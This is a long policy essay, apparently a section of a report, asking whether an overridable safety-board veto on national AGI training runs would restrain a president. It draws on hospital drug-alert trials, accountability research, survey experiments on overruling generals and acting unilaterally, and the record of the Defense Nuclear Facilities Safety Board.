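Four patients, however, did not get a drug they needed on time. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the longest delays lasted three days. None of the four came to harm, but the hospitals' ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six months of a planned seven. According to Penn Medicine's account, the board had at first objected to the study because it thought the new alert so obviously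 beneficial that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

Both sides of the argument over vetoes can cite this trial. People who have the right to override may not use it, even when a telephone call is enough, so friction can have a large effect without being absolute. For the same reason, an override does not reliably correct mistaken refusals. The four delays happened even though the clinicians could have used an override. A president might likewise fail to rescue a harmless and valuable project because nobody brought the case to the White House in time.

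The way the trial ended may also be relevant to a safety board. The four delays appeared in particular patients' records, but any bleeding the alert prevented did not, and the main result was a count of orders, not of patients saved. Some of the additional 85 or so orders that clinicians dropped may also have been justified, since about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. Critics of a safety board would have the advantage in a dispute over its record, because they could name a training run that started late, while its defenders could only guess whether it had prevented an accident.

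A milder obstacle did much less in a companion trial. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert on another risky pairing, warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the alert before continuing, while the other saw an ordinary passive warning. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Requiring a click to acknowledge a warning apparently adds nothing to the warning's effect. An override procedure in which the president initials a box might be no better.

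A 2018 systematic review by Powers and colleagues found 32 studies of hard stops, alerts that either block an action entirely or let it proceed only if a third party overrides them. Only four compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. Side effects included delayed care and doctors finding ways around the blocked procedure. TechTarget's summary mentions a study in which the researchers thought clinicians accepted hard stops because they rarely encountered them. The third-party rule makes these studies more relevant to a presidential override than most, but four comparisons are too few to show how much the third party contributed.

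### Bad alerts and inattention

Doctors override most of the alerts they see. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Researchers usually attribute this to alert fatigue. Critics of an overridable veto could cite these rates to argue that a president would override most vetoes too.

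A high override rate does not by itself show fatigue. If 10 of 100 alerts concern a real danger, a doctor who judges every case correctly overrides 90 and harms nobody, while a doctor who dismisses every alert unread overrides all 100 and misses every danger. Their override rates are similar, but only the second doctor shows habituation, a weakening response to a signal that has been repeated too often.

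Researchers tell these apart by asking pharmacists or doctors to review the records and judge whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert. It ranged from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The wide range for interactions suggests that hospitals differ greatly in what their software flags, how their doctors respond, or what their reviewers accept.

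In one of the studies, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. So doctors wrongly dismissed about 6% of all the allergy alerts and 69% of all the kidney alerts, even though they overrode both kinds at almost the same rate. A count of presidential overrides would likewise reveal little about whether they were justified unless someone also judged, case by case, whether the board had been right.

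We would expect people who are habituated to alerts to be indifferent to their content. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that doctors and other prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Most of those alerts deserved little attention, since in 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before. Only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy, and the rest concerned a related drug.

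But the prescribers hardly distinguished between better and worse alerts. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had already taken the drug and 98.8% when there was no record of this. They still overrode 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. The reason they selected most often from the menu was a promise to take precautions. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the software's default.

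Masud and colleagues therefore consider two explanations: most of the alerts were wrong, or overriding had become automatic. Both are probably true, and the first may well have caused the second, because bad alerts train people to ignore good ones. In the five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that examined the consequences, inappropriate overrides were associated with more harm from drugs.

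The Alabama software offered a menu of reasons and produced an average of 278 alerts a day, whereas the antibiotic prompt required a sentence in the doctor's own words and applied to illnesses that each clinician saw about 30 times a year. The Alabama figures come from past records, not an experiment, and the two settings differed in too many other ways to show whether the rarity of the prompt or the written reason explains the different results. But the results don't support the idea that people ignore every warning they can override. People are most likely to ignore a warning that they can dismiss with a click and that usually appears for no good reason.

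Even reasonably designed alerts often fail, though. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* covers 28 studies of alerts meant to discourage unnecessary tests and treatments, and only 12 had clearly favourable results.

### When expecting to explain improves thinking

Having to give a reason might make a president think harder, as well as making an override more troublesome. Psychologists have studied the effect on thinking since the 1980s, mostly by telling some participants in an experiment that they will have to justify their judgements to somebody. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the results in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1999 and found that accountability improves thinking only under rather special conditions.

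Having to explain a decision does not make people weigh the evidence better if they know what their audience believes or have already committed themselves to a position. Those who know the audience's view tend to adopt it because that is easiest, which Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic. Those who have already committed themselves use their effort to defend their position, and their thinking becomes more rigid.

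People think more self-critically if they learn before making up their minds that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. Since they can't tell which answer the audience will like, they try to anticipate a range of objections. In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants judged a defendant after reading evidence from a murder case. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. Telling participants before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict removed this bias, but telling them afterwards did not.

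Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how the person reached the decision. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that people also need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

The antibiotic prompt met few of these conditions. It appeared after the doctor had chosen the drug, and the guideline in the window made clear what colleagues were supposed to think. If Lerner and Tetlock are right, the doctors were probably conforming rather than reasoning more carefully. Conformity was good enough there because the guideline was right about most patients. It would be less useful in a president whose audience was wrong. Voters who mainly want to beat a rival country would reward an explanation about the rival, and a president could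 write one without reading the safety report.

Timing may be the greater difficulty. By the time the board refuses a training run, the president may already have defended it in speeches. If the duty to explain begins only then, the president will probably produce a better defence of the decision already made. A president who knew months earlier that a reasoned decision would be due, and who had said nothing about the run in public, would be more like the participants who benefited.

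A future inquiry may be the audience whose views a president can least predict, because the president cannot know who will sit on it or what will have happened by then. But an inquiry after a disaster is likely to focus on the outcome, and researchers have generally been more sceptical of holding people accountable for outcomes than for how they decide. An official who expects to be judged on results alone may concentrate on avoiding blame.

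### Where a president differs from a prescriber

A president would probably see too few refusals to develop the warning fatigue found in hospitals. Fatigue is more plausible among the engineers, who might see automated safety warnings every day and learn to dismiss them long before anything reached the board. Critics predict that the veto itself will weaken as the public and officials get used to overrides. Prescribing trials cannot test this political effect, because doctors do not override warnings in front of an electorate.

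Having to make a telephone call can deter a junior doctor in the middle of a shift, but a president can have an assistant make the call and a lawyer draft the reason. An obstacle modelled on the Philadelphia alert would therefore probably do little to deter a president. To have a comparable effect, it would have to require something only the president can supply, such as a personal signature on a public document, or impose a wait that extra staff cannot shorten.

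The doctors in the antibiotic trials also had little reason to insist on prescribing. A patient with a cold might leave disappointed, but little else depended on the prescription, and most doctors presumably agreed with the guideline in principle. A little friction has the most effect on people who are nearly indifferent, as these doctors were. A president who believes that national security depends on a training run cares much more about the outcome. The Philadelphia trial is a closer comparison, since some of its clinicians were treating seriously ill patients, but they still had no political stake in showing that the alert was wrong.

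An average effect measured over many decisions is also hard to apply to a president, who may face only a few. A 7-point reduction is a substantial benefit across thousands of visits because it reliably prevents many unnecessary prescriptions. If a written-reason rule reduced the chance of a dangerous override by the same 7 points, it could be well worth having, given how grave the harm might be. But it would change only about one such decision in fourteen, and a president might not face fourteen in two terms, so no one could tell from a single presidency whether the rule was working.

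## Survey experiments on the public cost of overruling advisers

A president's staff can draft explanations and make telephone calls about an override, but they cannot stop voters from disapproving of it. In the cost model, the president weighs that disapproval, among other things, against the value of a project. Political scientists have used survey experiments to measure something close to this disapproval.

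In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a short news story, called a vignette, and then ask everyone the same question to measure the effect of the detail they changed. An ordinary poll cannot isolate this effect, because people who dislike a president may also be more likely to hear about an override. The poll would then show disapproval among those who had heard, even if the news changed no one's mind.

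### A general who disagrees with the president

In *Danger Close*, Robinson (2018) gave two vignettes to 1,000 Americans in December 2016. In one, Russia has begun small-scale bombing inside a former Soviet state and moved more troops to the border, claiming to support ethnic Russians there. That state has been on good terms with the United States but has no formal security agreement with it. After meeting policy advisers, the American president tells the press that the United States should strongly consider military intervention to deter further violence. Robinson randomly varied whether the president was a Democrat or a Republican.

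For some respondents the story ended there. The others read one more sentence, in which an Army general gave an opinion on intervening without giving a reason. In one version, the commander of American forces in the region wrote in a respected newspaper that intervention would be wise, and in another that it would be unwise. In a third, the press had obtained a classified memo in which the commander called it unwise. In a fourth, a retired general who once held the command said on television that it would be unwise. Respondents then rated their agreement with intervening on a five-point scale. The other vignette, about a dictator attacking protesters, followed the same pattern.

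Across both stories, a general's backing raised support for intervention by 2 percentage points and a general's opposition lowered it by 8. In the Russian story, 30.8% of respondents favoured intervention when the general supported it and 20.7% when the general opposed it. The newspaper article reduced support by about 5 points, the leaked memo by nearly 10 and the retired general by nearly 11, although the differences between these three could be due to chance. The memo is the most relevant to a national AGI project, which might classify its safety board's refusals. If the public reacted to a leaked refusal as respondents did to the memo, classifying the refusal would protect the president only while it stayed secret.

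Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013), in *Listening to the Generals*, had already found a similar pattern among 5,500 Americans in the summer of 2012. They asked about real and hypothetical interventions, telling some respondents that military leaders were in favour, others that they were opposed, and the rest nothing about the military's views. Opposition reduced support for using force by an average of 7 points and endorsement raised it by 3, according to Brookings' *Which Military Opinions To Listen To*.

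Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) ran a larger set of experiments, with nearly 12,000 interviews, that suggests why. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, they concluded that officers' views mainly affect whether people see a mission as legitimate and, to a lesser degree, whether they expect it to succeed. A safety board's refusal might likewise make a president's decision to proceed seem less legitimate to voters who cannot follow the technical argument but think a president should not proceed without the experts' approval.

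The Brookings article objects that officers have special knowledge of a mission's costs and risks, but not of whether the mission is worthwhile. The same objection applies to a safety board, which knows better than the president whether a model passed its tests, but not whether falling behind a rival would be worse than overriding the veto. A president could therefore accept everything in the board's report and still defend the override. Robinson's vignettes don't include any reply from the president.

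These experiments also don't describe an override. The president has only said that intervention deserves serious consideration, so respondents were reacting to a disagreement. They rated the intervention, not the president. A president who went ahead after the general objected might have looked reckless to some respondents and resolute to others.

### Choosing which expert to quote

A president who expects trouble can look for a friendlier adviser. Michael Kenwick and Sarah Maxey tested how much this helps in an experiment reported in *You and Whose Army?*, published in The Journal of Politics. Respondents read a statement by an invented president about a possible counterterrorism raid. It said that the decision followed the recommendation of the national security adviser, who was either a general or a civilian. Significantly more people approved of the president when the adviser was a general,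 except when a raid clearly succeeded, in which case the adviser's background made no difference.

The general also took some of the blame. When the raid failed, 38.6% of those who had read about a civilian adviser held the president responsible, compared with 25.8% of those who had read about a general. Real presidents seem to know that military advice can reduce the blame they receive. Kenwick and Maxey examined 798 presidential addresses and found that George W. Bush referred to military advice more often as casualties rose early in the 2007 troop surge in Iraq.

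A president overriding a safety board could quote a prominent AI scientist who thinks the run is safe. Voters would then see experts disagreeing, which would damage the president less than appearing to ignore the only expert advice available.

Public opinion can also influence the advisers. In an experiment, Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that American military officers were less likely to recommend force when the public opposed it. A safety board might likewise hesitate to refuse a popular project, which is also the kind a president could insist on with the least public backlash.

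### Whether voters mind a president acting alone

Overriding a board is also a unilateral act, one the president takes without Congress. Researchers disagree about whether Americans punish presidents simply for acting unilaterally.

*The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, by Reeves and Rogowski, found that people think less of candidates who promise to act without Congress. About 1,700 adults read about three invented presidential candidates, identified only by surname. Jones wanted to let doctors in veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, Davis wanted tax breaks for corporations, and Smith wanted to send more troops to Eastern Europe. Some respondents read that the candidates would act without Congress, some read that they would work with Congress to pass a bill, and the rest read nothing about the method. The table shows how much a promise to act alone changed the responses, in percentage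 points.

| Candidate's aim | Support for the candidate, against passing a bill | Support for the candidate, against no stated method | Approval on the issue, against passing a bill | Approval on the issue, against no stated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | −12 | −16 | −19 | −22 |
| Corporate tax breaks | −9 | −5 | −12 | −11 |
| Troops to Eastern Europe | −3 | −7 | −6 | −12 |

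The 3-point fall in support for Candidate Smith, whose case is most like an AGI race, could easily be due to chance. But the penalties tended to be largest among respondents who shared the candidate's policy views. This supports the case for the veto, since a president has little support to lose among people who opposed the project anyway. Acting alone also didn't make the candidates look like stronger leaders.

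Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from five experiments about real presidents and policies. In one experiment, half the respondents read that President Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through legislation, and half that he was doing it unilaterally. Support was 73% in the first group and 71% in the second, a difference that chance could explain. Christenson and Kriner reported that neither Democrats nor Republicans cared which method he used. When they asked about executive action in general, Democrats strongly supported it and Republicans almost uniformly opposed it. Telling people that Obama had acted because Congress was gridlocked changed only independents' opinions.

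The results differ partly because of what respondents knew about the politician. Those who read about "Candidate Jones" had no party, record or face to judge, so the promise to bypass Congress stood out, while those who read about Obama already had an opinion of him. The questions also differed. The student loan experiment measured support for Obama's effort, while Reeves and Rogowski measured support for the candidate as well as approval on the issue.

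However, Reeves and Rogowski have a good argument for using invented candidates. Real presidents choose when to act alone, and they presumably avoid it where they expect a backlash. Studying only the actions they took would then make the public look more tolerant than it is. Studies of safety vetoes face the same problem. If a president upholds a refusal because overriding it would cause an outcry, there is no outcry to measure.

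The two sets of results are compatible if voters mildly dislike unilateral action but care much more about who is acting and for what purpose. Neither team isolated the effect of knowing the president's identity, so this remains a guess. The experiments with a real president are probably the better guide to an override that has already happened, because voters would know who had signed the order.

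Later studies have not settled the matter. *Unilateral Inaction* (Reeves and Rogowski 2022) compared a president acting alone with one leaving things as they were. That comparison is closer to an overridable veto, since a refused training run does not happen unless the president intervenes. The study again found a penalty for acting alone in three policy areas, even among people who agreed with the president.

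Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, surveyed more than 8,000 adults about COVID-19 policies and found no evidence that people judged the policies differently if the president bypassed Congress. A president who overrides a safety board will probably describe the race with a rival as an emergency, so this result counts against relying on the public's respect for procedure. *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, which describes a panel survey from before the 2020 election, criticises the usual experiments on unilateral presidential action for failing to separate the president's position, the method and the result.

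Opposition from other politicians may matter more than the procedure. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) reports five further experiments in which objections from Congress, whether constitutional or about the policy, reduced support for executive action across a range of policy areas. Members of Congress could use a safety board's written refusal to support either kind of objection, if they were allowed to see it and talk about it. Organised opposition outside a legislature can also work, as it did in 2022 when Ontario's government repealed a law that overrode workers' constitutional rights.

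### When an override would cost support

There seems to be no published survey experiment in which a president overrules a scientific or safety adviser, and probably none about an AI safety board, even in 2025 and 2026. The nearest recent evidence is a 2025 poll of 31,062 Americans by a group of universities including the University of Rochester. According to the Shorenstein Center, an average of 48% disapproved and 21% approved of the Trump administration's recent actions on science, which included firing staff at the federal weather and oceans agency. The poll does not show whether these actions turned people against the president or whether people disliked the actions because they already opposed him.

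The findings about generals are therefore the best available guide to when overruling a board would lose a president public support. First, voters have to hear about it. Everyone in a survey experiment reads the story, but many voters would miss a real override or forget it. If one voter in four heard about an override and those voters reacted as Robinson's respondents did, an 8-point fall would shrink to 2 points across the electorate.

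The people who hear about an override may also be those who already oppose the president. YouGov asked Americans about the Trump administration's decision to summon all the country's generals and admirals to a meeting in Virginia. Among those who had heard a lot about it, 59% disapproved, while those who had heard little or nothing were about evenly divided. But the group that had heard a lot was disproportionately Democratic, so the publicity may have changed few minds.

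Voters also have to trust the adviser. In Robinson's experiment, a general's opposition had nearly three times as much effect on people with high confidence in the military as on everyone else. Gallup found in 2016 that 73% of Americans had high confidence in the military. A new AI safety board would have no such reputation, and most people would never have heard of it. People tend to rely more on trusted sources when they know little about a subject, and few voters know how to judge a training run, so the board's opposition could influence them, but only if they had come to trust the board.

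Board members could lose that trust by entering party politics. Robinson also found that retired officers who become political activists lose credibility mainly with supporters of the other party. A board member who resigned over an override and then campaigned against the president would risk losing credibility with the president's own supporters, whose desertion would hurt the president most.

In Robinson's vignettes, a general's objection to the president's plan lowered support even within the president's own party. Support fell by about 7 points among Democrats when the president was a Democrat, and by nearly 11 points among Republicans when the president was a Republican. These losses among the president's own voters offer some encouragement to defenders of an overridable veto.

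Attitudes to procedure can follow party closely, though. *The New View on American Defense*, a 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs, found that only 32% of Republicans with an opinion thought the president should seek approval from Congress before ordering military action abroad, down 47 points from the last year of the Biden administration. If party leaders made a safety board's refusals a partisan issue, the president's supporters might change their minds about the board just as quickly.

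### From survey answers to a president's decision

All these figures come from people answering questions about a few sentences they have just read, usually with no competing news and no reply from the president. Voters would judge a real override months or years later, alongside the economy and everything else the president had done.

Support for a policy can also fall without a similar fall in support for the president. In an interview with WashU (2026), Dino Christenson said that President Trump's approval rating a year into his second term was in line with historical patterns. This was after American forces had captured the Venezuelan president without authorisation from Congress. Christenson's experiments had suggested that Congress could turn the public against a president, but he now thought that public opinion had "given way" as an informal check on unilateral action and that the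 ballot box was increasingly the only check left.

A president in a second term cannot run again, so even that check works only indirectly. Members of Congress from the president's party still have to face voters, and they may refuse to fund the next stage of an AGI project if an override has become unpopular. The president may also want the party to win the next election, or worry about being remembered for an accident. But a president who expects to be remembered for winning the race with a rival country could decide to accept a drop of a few points in the polls.

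## The nuclear safety board whose advice the government may refuse

Successive American governments have dealt with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board since 1989, whereas survey respondents react to one disagreement in one sitting. The Board advises the energy secretary on about 100 facilities at ten sites where the Energy Department handles nuclear weapons, their materials and their waste. The secretary may refuse its formal recommendations but has to give reasons. The Board is probably the closest existing model for an overridable veto in a national AGI project, because the accidents it guards against are rare but grave, much of the work is secret, and officials justify the pace by rivalry with other countries.

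Strictly speaking, the arrangement is comply-or-explain, because work continues while the secretary considers how to respond. The president decides only on the most urgent warnings.

The president appoints nuclear safety experts to the Board's five seats, subject to the Senate's approval, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. The Board has about 110 staff, including inspectors at five of the sites, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

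### The compromise of 1988

From the Second World War until the late 1980s, the Energy Department and its predecessors ran the nuclear weapons complex without independent oversight. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared for the Board, explains that the arms race had justified the complex's secrecy and its habit of putting production before safety. That justification weakened as the Cold War wound down. The Chernobyl accident alarmed the public, and reports of safety and environmental problems at the ageing American plants accumulated.

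The debate in Congress was mostly about how much power an outside safety body should have, not whether to create one. Officials didn't yet know how many weapons the country would need. Some feared that a full regulator would cause so much delay and expense that it would amount to "unilateral disarmament", and many thought regulation was ill suited to such complex technical questions. But officials also accepted that the public would stop supporting nuclear deterrence unless the plants became safer and someone credible was checking them.

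Congress therefore gave the Board no power to make rules, impose penalties or stop work. It did give the Board the right to have its advice answered, and the power to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and impose reporting requirements that bind the secretary. Lawmakers wanted members eminent enough to be hard to ignore, but also expected them to respect the department's duty to maintain the arsenal without unjustifiable delay.

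### What a refusal involves

The table shows how a recommendation proceeds under section 2286d of title 42 of the US Code, in the version the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023) published.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The Board sends the secretary a draft with its findings and data | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Recommendation | The Board publishes it and invites comments | "Promptly", with 30 days for comments |
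| First answer | The secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, in writing | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 more if the Board agrees |
| Reply to any rejection | The Board reaffirms or revises the recommendation | No limit |
| Final decision | The secretary decides, publishes the reasons and reports to six congressional committees | 30 days for the decision |
| Plan | The secretary explains how the department will carry out what it has accepted | 90 days, plus up to 45 more if the secretary tells Congress why |
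| Completion | The department carries out the plan | One year, or a report to Congress on the delay |

A secretary who wants to refuse a recommendation has to do it twice. If the secretary rejects even one part, the recommendation goes back to the Board, and the secretary makes a final decision only after the Board replies. Either side can back down in the second round, and sometimes a new secretary has taken office by then. The report to Congress at the end informs the committees but gives them no vote. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 03* noted in January 2020 that Congress can't make the department accept a recommendation it has rejected.

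Accepting a recommendation doesn't fully commit the secretary to carrying it out. The secretary may later decide that doing so is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would affect the department's ability to meet the annual requirements for the weapons stockpile. In either case the secretary sends a report to the president and the six committees. The threshold for the stockpile exception is low, since the work need only "affect" the department's ability to meet those requirements, not prevent it from meeting them.

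The duty to publish does not cover classified information, and the secretary can also restrict public access to some unclassified nuclear information. The statute makes no similar exception for the reports to Congress, so the committees should still learn of a refusal whose reasons are secret.

If the Board decides that a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it sends the recommendation to the president as well as the energy secretary, with a copy to the defence secretary. Once the president has received it, the Board promptly publishes it and sends it to the committees. The energy secretary gives an opinion, and the president makes the decision and must promptly tell the committees what it was and why. This is the closest the statute comes to a presidential override. The president has to give reasons for a refusal only to Congress, even though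 the energy secretary must publish the reasons for refusing a routine recommendation.

None of these steps stops the work. The Board has to review the design of every new facility before construction begins, but under the statute nothing it does or fails to do may delay or prevent the secretary's construction of the facility. The Board also cannot shut down a plant that is already running.

In the simple cost model, delay discourages a president from overriding a refusal because the project is halted in the meantime. Here delay has the opposite effect because the plant keeps operating as before. A secretary who takes every permitted day, including the longest extension for the first answer, can spend about 150 days on the draft and the two answers, not counting the Board's own time.

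### Three disputed recommendations

In the Board's first twenty years, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation and drew up a plan for each one. Offenhauer attributes this partly to the requirement to respond within a fixed time. Later disputes show that a response can still leave much unresolved.

Recommendation 2010-1, issued in October 2010, dealt with how the department decides whether a plant is safe enough. Under the department's guideline, safety controls should keep the radiation dose at the site boundary below 25 rem in a serious accident, but a few older plants could not meet it. The Board wanted the department to treat the guideline as a firm requirement, draw up plans for those plants and write the relevant standard into its nuclear safety regulation.

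Energy Secretary Steven Chu partially accepted the recommendation in February 2011. He agreed with its intent but would not promise to put the standard into the regulation, or commit to particular criteria before the department had finished revising the standard. In April the Board reaffirmed the recommendation and said it had not meant to require some of the things Chu objected to, such as a numerical calculation of risk. The Department of Energy welcomed these clarifications in its *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010-1* (2011), but Chu's final answer in May was the same as in February. The two sides had moved closer mainly because the Board interpreted its own request more mildly.

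The department went further in 2019, over the tritium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board believed that some accidents there, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose workers to very high doses of radiation, and in June it recommended better protection. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for weapons, rejected the recommendation in September. SRS Watch's *An Ominous Sign for Safety at DOE Sites* (2019), a campaign group's press release, said the department had never before rejected one of the Board's recommendations.

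The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reaffirmed the recommendation in December 2019, and Gordon-Hagerty gave her final refusal in January 2020. She said that the existing protection was adequate and that improvements already under way made further measures "unnecessarily duplicative". The Board's December letter had suggested a different reason, that the people at risk were mostly workers on the site. In 2018 the department had issued an order that tried to exclude workers from the Board's oversight, although the statute includes them. At a public hearing that August, a senior official had said that the department might reject a recommendation about worker safety at this plant.

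Defenders of an overridable veto expect a refusal to leave a record and identify who decided. This refusal did so imperfectly. Gordon-Hagerty's letter stated that the refusal was the secretary's final decision, but the secretary did not sign the letter. Exchange Monitor reported that the department had three months to explain the refusal to Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020) did not announce that the explanation was ready until June.

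In October 2023, after the refusal, the Board used its power to impose reporting requirements and asked the department for a yearly account of safety improvements at the tritium plant. If the Board could only make recommendations, it would have had to start again with a new one.

In August 2018 the department proposed several changes to the regulation, including ending its yearly approval of each plant's updated safety analysis. The Board thought the changes would weaken the regulation, and in February 2020 it issued Recommendation 2020-1, which proposed strengthening the regulation instead.

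Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette answered on 11 June, the last day the longest extension allowed. The Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020) described the answer as a partial acceptance. Brouillette rejected eight of the recommendation's 11 parts and partially accepted the other three. Of the eight, he rejected five because the department was already considering those subjects as it revised the regulation, and three because they fell outside the revision.

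The department published the revised regulation in October 2020, while the Board was still working on its reply. An automatic pause would have made the department wait. By the time the Board reaffirmed an updated version of its recommendation in June 2021, there was a new president and a new energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm. She accepted all 13 parts in September, 99 days after the Board's letter, although the statute allows 30.

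The acceptance committed the department to very little. In the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (October 2021), dated 20 months after the original recommendation, Granholm still considered the existing rules adequate. The department would study whether to change the regulation, but it argued that administrative law did not let it promise the outcome of a future rule-making. It accepted a proposal for an independent review but did not agree that there was a safety concern.

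### Counting the answers

| Recommendation | First answer | The Board's reply | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010-1, safety analysis | Partial acceptance | Reaffirmed, with clarifications | Partial acceptance, unchanged |
| 2019-2, tritium plant | Refusal | Reaffirmed | Refusal |
| 2020-1, nuclear safety rules | Partial acceptance, with 8 of 11 parts rejected | Revised and reaffirmed | Acceptance, with no promise to change the regulation |

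Secretaries refused no whole recommendations in the first twenty years and at least one after that. Counting rejected parts would give a higher total, since Brouillette made eight rejections in a single letter. The Board and the department didn't always agree on what counted as a rejection. In 2011 the Board said the department had rejected two parts of a recommendation about a plant for treating radioactive waste at the Hanford site in Washington state. The department replied that it shared the Board's aim on one part and was still deciding whether it needed the large-scale tests the Board wanted. On the other, it proposed to work with the Board's staff on a definition.

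An override rate from this record would therefore depend heavily on who classified the answers. It would also be based on few cases, because the Board rarely makes formal recommendations. In the 2024 financial year it sent the department 20 letters with technical reports about safety problems, ten of which required a response. Its only formal recommendation that year came in January 2024, and it has issued none since.

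### What acceptance proves

The department's acceptance of a recommendation is weak evidence that a plant became safer. In 2012 the Board recommended decontaminating a building at Savannah River, where a fire could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above the annual limit. Six years later the department had still not resolved the problem to the Board's satisfaction, according to ProPublica's *nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018). If SRS Watch is right that the first refusal came in 2019, the department had not refused this recommendation. In July 2026, nearly five years after Granholm accepted Recommendation 2020-1, the department had still not delivered some of the work it had promised the Board in its plan.

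The duty to explain refusals may encourage secretaries to accept recommendations vaguely, because that is easier than rejecting them. A secretary who rejects a recommendation has to defend the decision in a second round and then report to six committees. Accepting it in general terms avoids both steps, and the secretary has to explain the delay only if the work takes longer than a year. There is no evidence that Granholm or anyone else accepted a recommendation in order to shelve it.

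The early record of unanimous acceptance could also mean that the Board asked only for what it expected to get. Congress had wanted members who would balance safety against production, and the statute requires them to consider whether their proposals are technically and economically feasible. In 2013 Congress added a draft stage, which gives the secretary a chance to object before a recommendation is public. That stage came too late to explain the first twenty years, though informal conversations might have had the same effect. To settle the matter, someone would have to find the recommendations that members considered and dropped.

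The later disputes are evidence that the Board did not censor itself to protect its acceptance rate, at least in those years. It issued the tritium recommendation ten months after an official warned that the department might reject it. It issued Recommendation 2020-1 after the department defended its existing rules in comments on the draft.

A recommendation can have an effect even when the government's answer to it is disputed. While the Board and the department were arguing over the Hanford tests, the Board's technical staff confirmed whistleblowers' warnings that the waste plant's design was unsafe. Congressional hearings followed, and the department changed the design. Malone, in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, credits the Board's intervention for the change, but whistleblowers and Congress clearly contributed too. The case supports the claim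 that a documented objection helps other people put pressure on the government, even if the formal answer is evasive.

### How the seats emptied

Refusing a recommendation takes months and leaves a record in letters. A president can avoid both by leaving seats on the Board empty, since the Board normally needs a quorum of three members to make a recommendation.

The Board last had all five members in 2017. It first lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden, and regained it in July 2024. It lost its quorum again at the end of January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Two members remained until 18 October 2025, when Thomas Summers finished a second term. According to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025), this left Patricia Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, as the only member.

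A reform meant to improve the Board made this worse. After years of quarrels among members, Congress changed the law so that they could no longer stay on after their terms ended, unless leaving would deprive the Board of a quorum. In October 2025 the Board already lacked a quorum, so the exception did not apply and Summers had to leave. Replacing members is also slow. The last two to join each told GAO that more than a year had passed between their nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is vacant, so Lee arrived with only about three years to serve.

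The statute has a weak fallback for such gaps. For up to a year after the Board loses its quorum, the chair may make recommendations if another member agrees and 30 days have passed since the chair notified Congress of the gap. This presumably explains how the Board issued its January 2024 recommendation, on vehicles carrying radioactive material at Los Alamos, with only two members. When Summers left, Lee had no other member to agree with her, so on a plain reading of the statute the Board lost its power to make recommendations that day, about three months before the year ran out. GAO's report focused on the one-year limit, after which the Board could offer the department only non-binding advice.

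The secretary's duty to respond to new Board recommendations lapsed, though the secretary had never been bound to follow them. A formal recommendation requires the secretary to answer publicly by a deadline and, if the secretary refuses it, to publish the decision and report to Congress. The department can leave informal advice unanswered, so nobody has to take responsibility for rejecting it.

Congress foresaw that presidents might be slow to fill seats. If the president has not nominated a successor within 180 days of the end of a term, the White House must send the Senate Armed Services Committee its reasons and a plan, then report again every 90 days until there is a nominee. This is another comply-or-explain rule, but the explanations need not be published, and a poor one does not restore the Board's powers.

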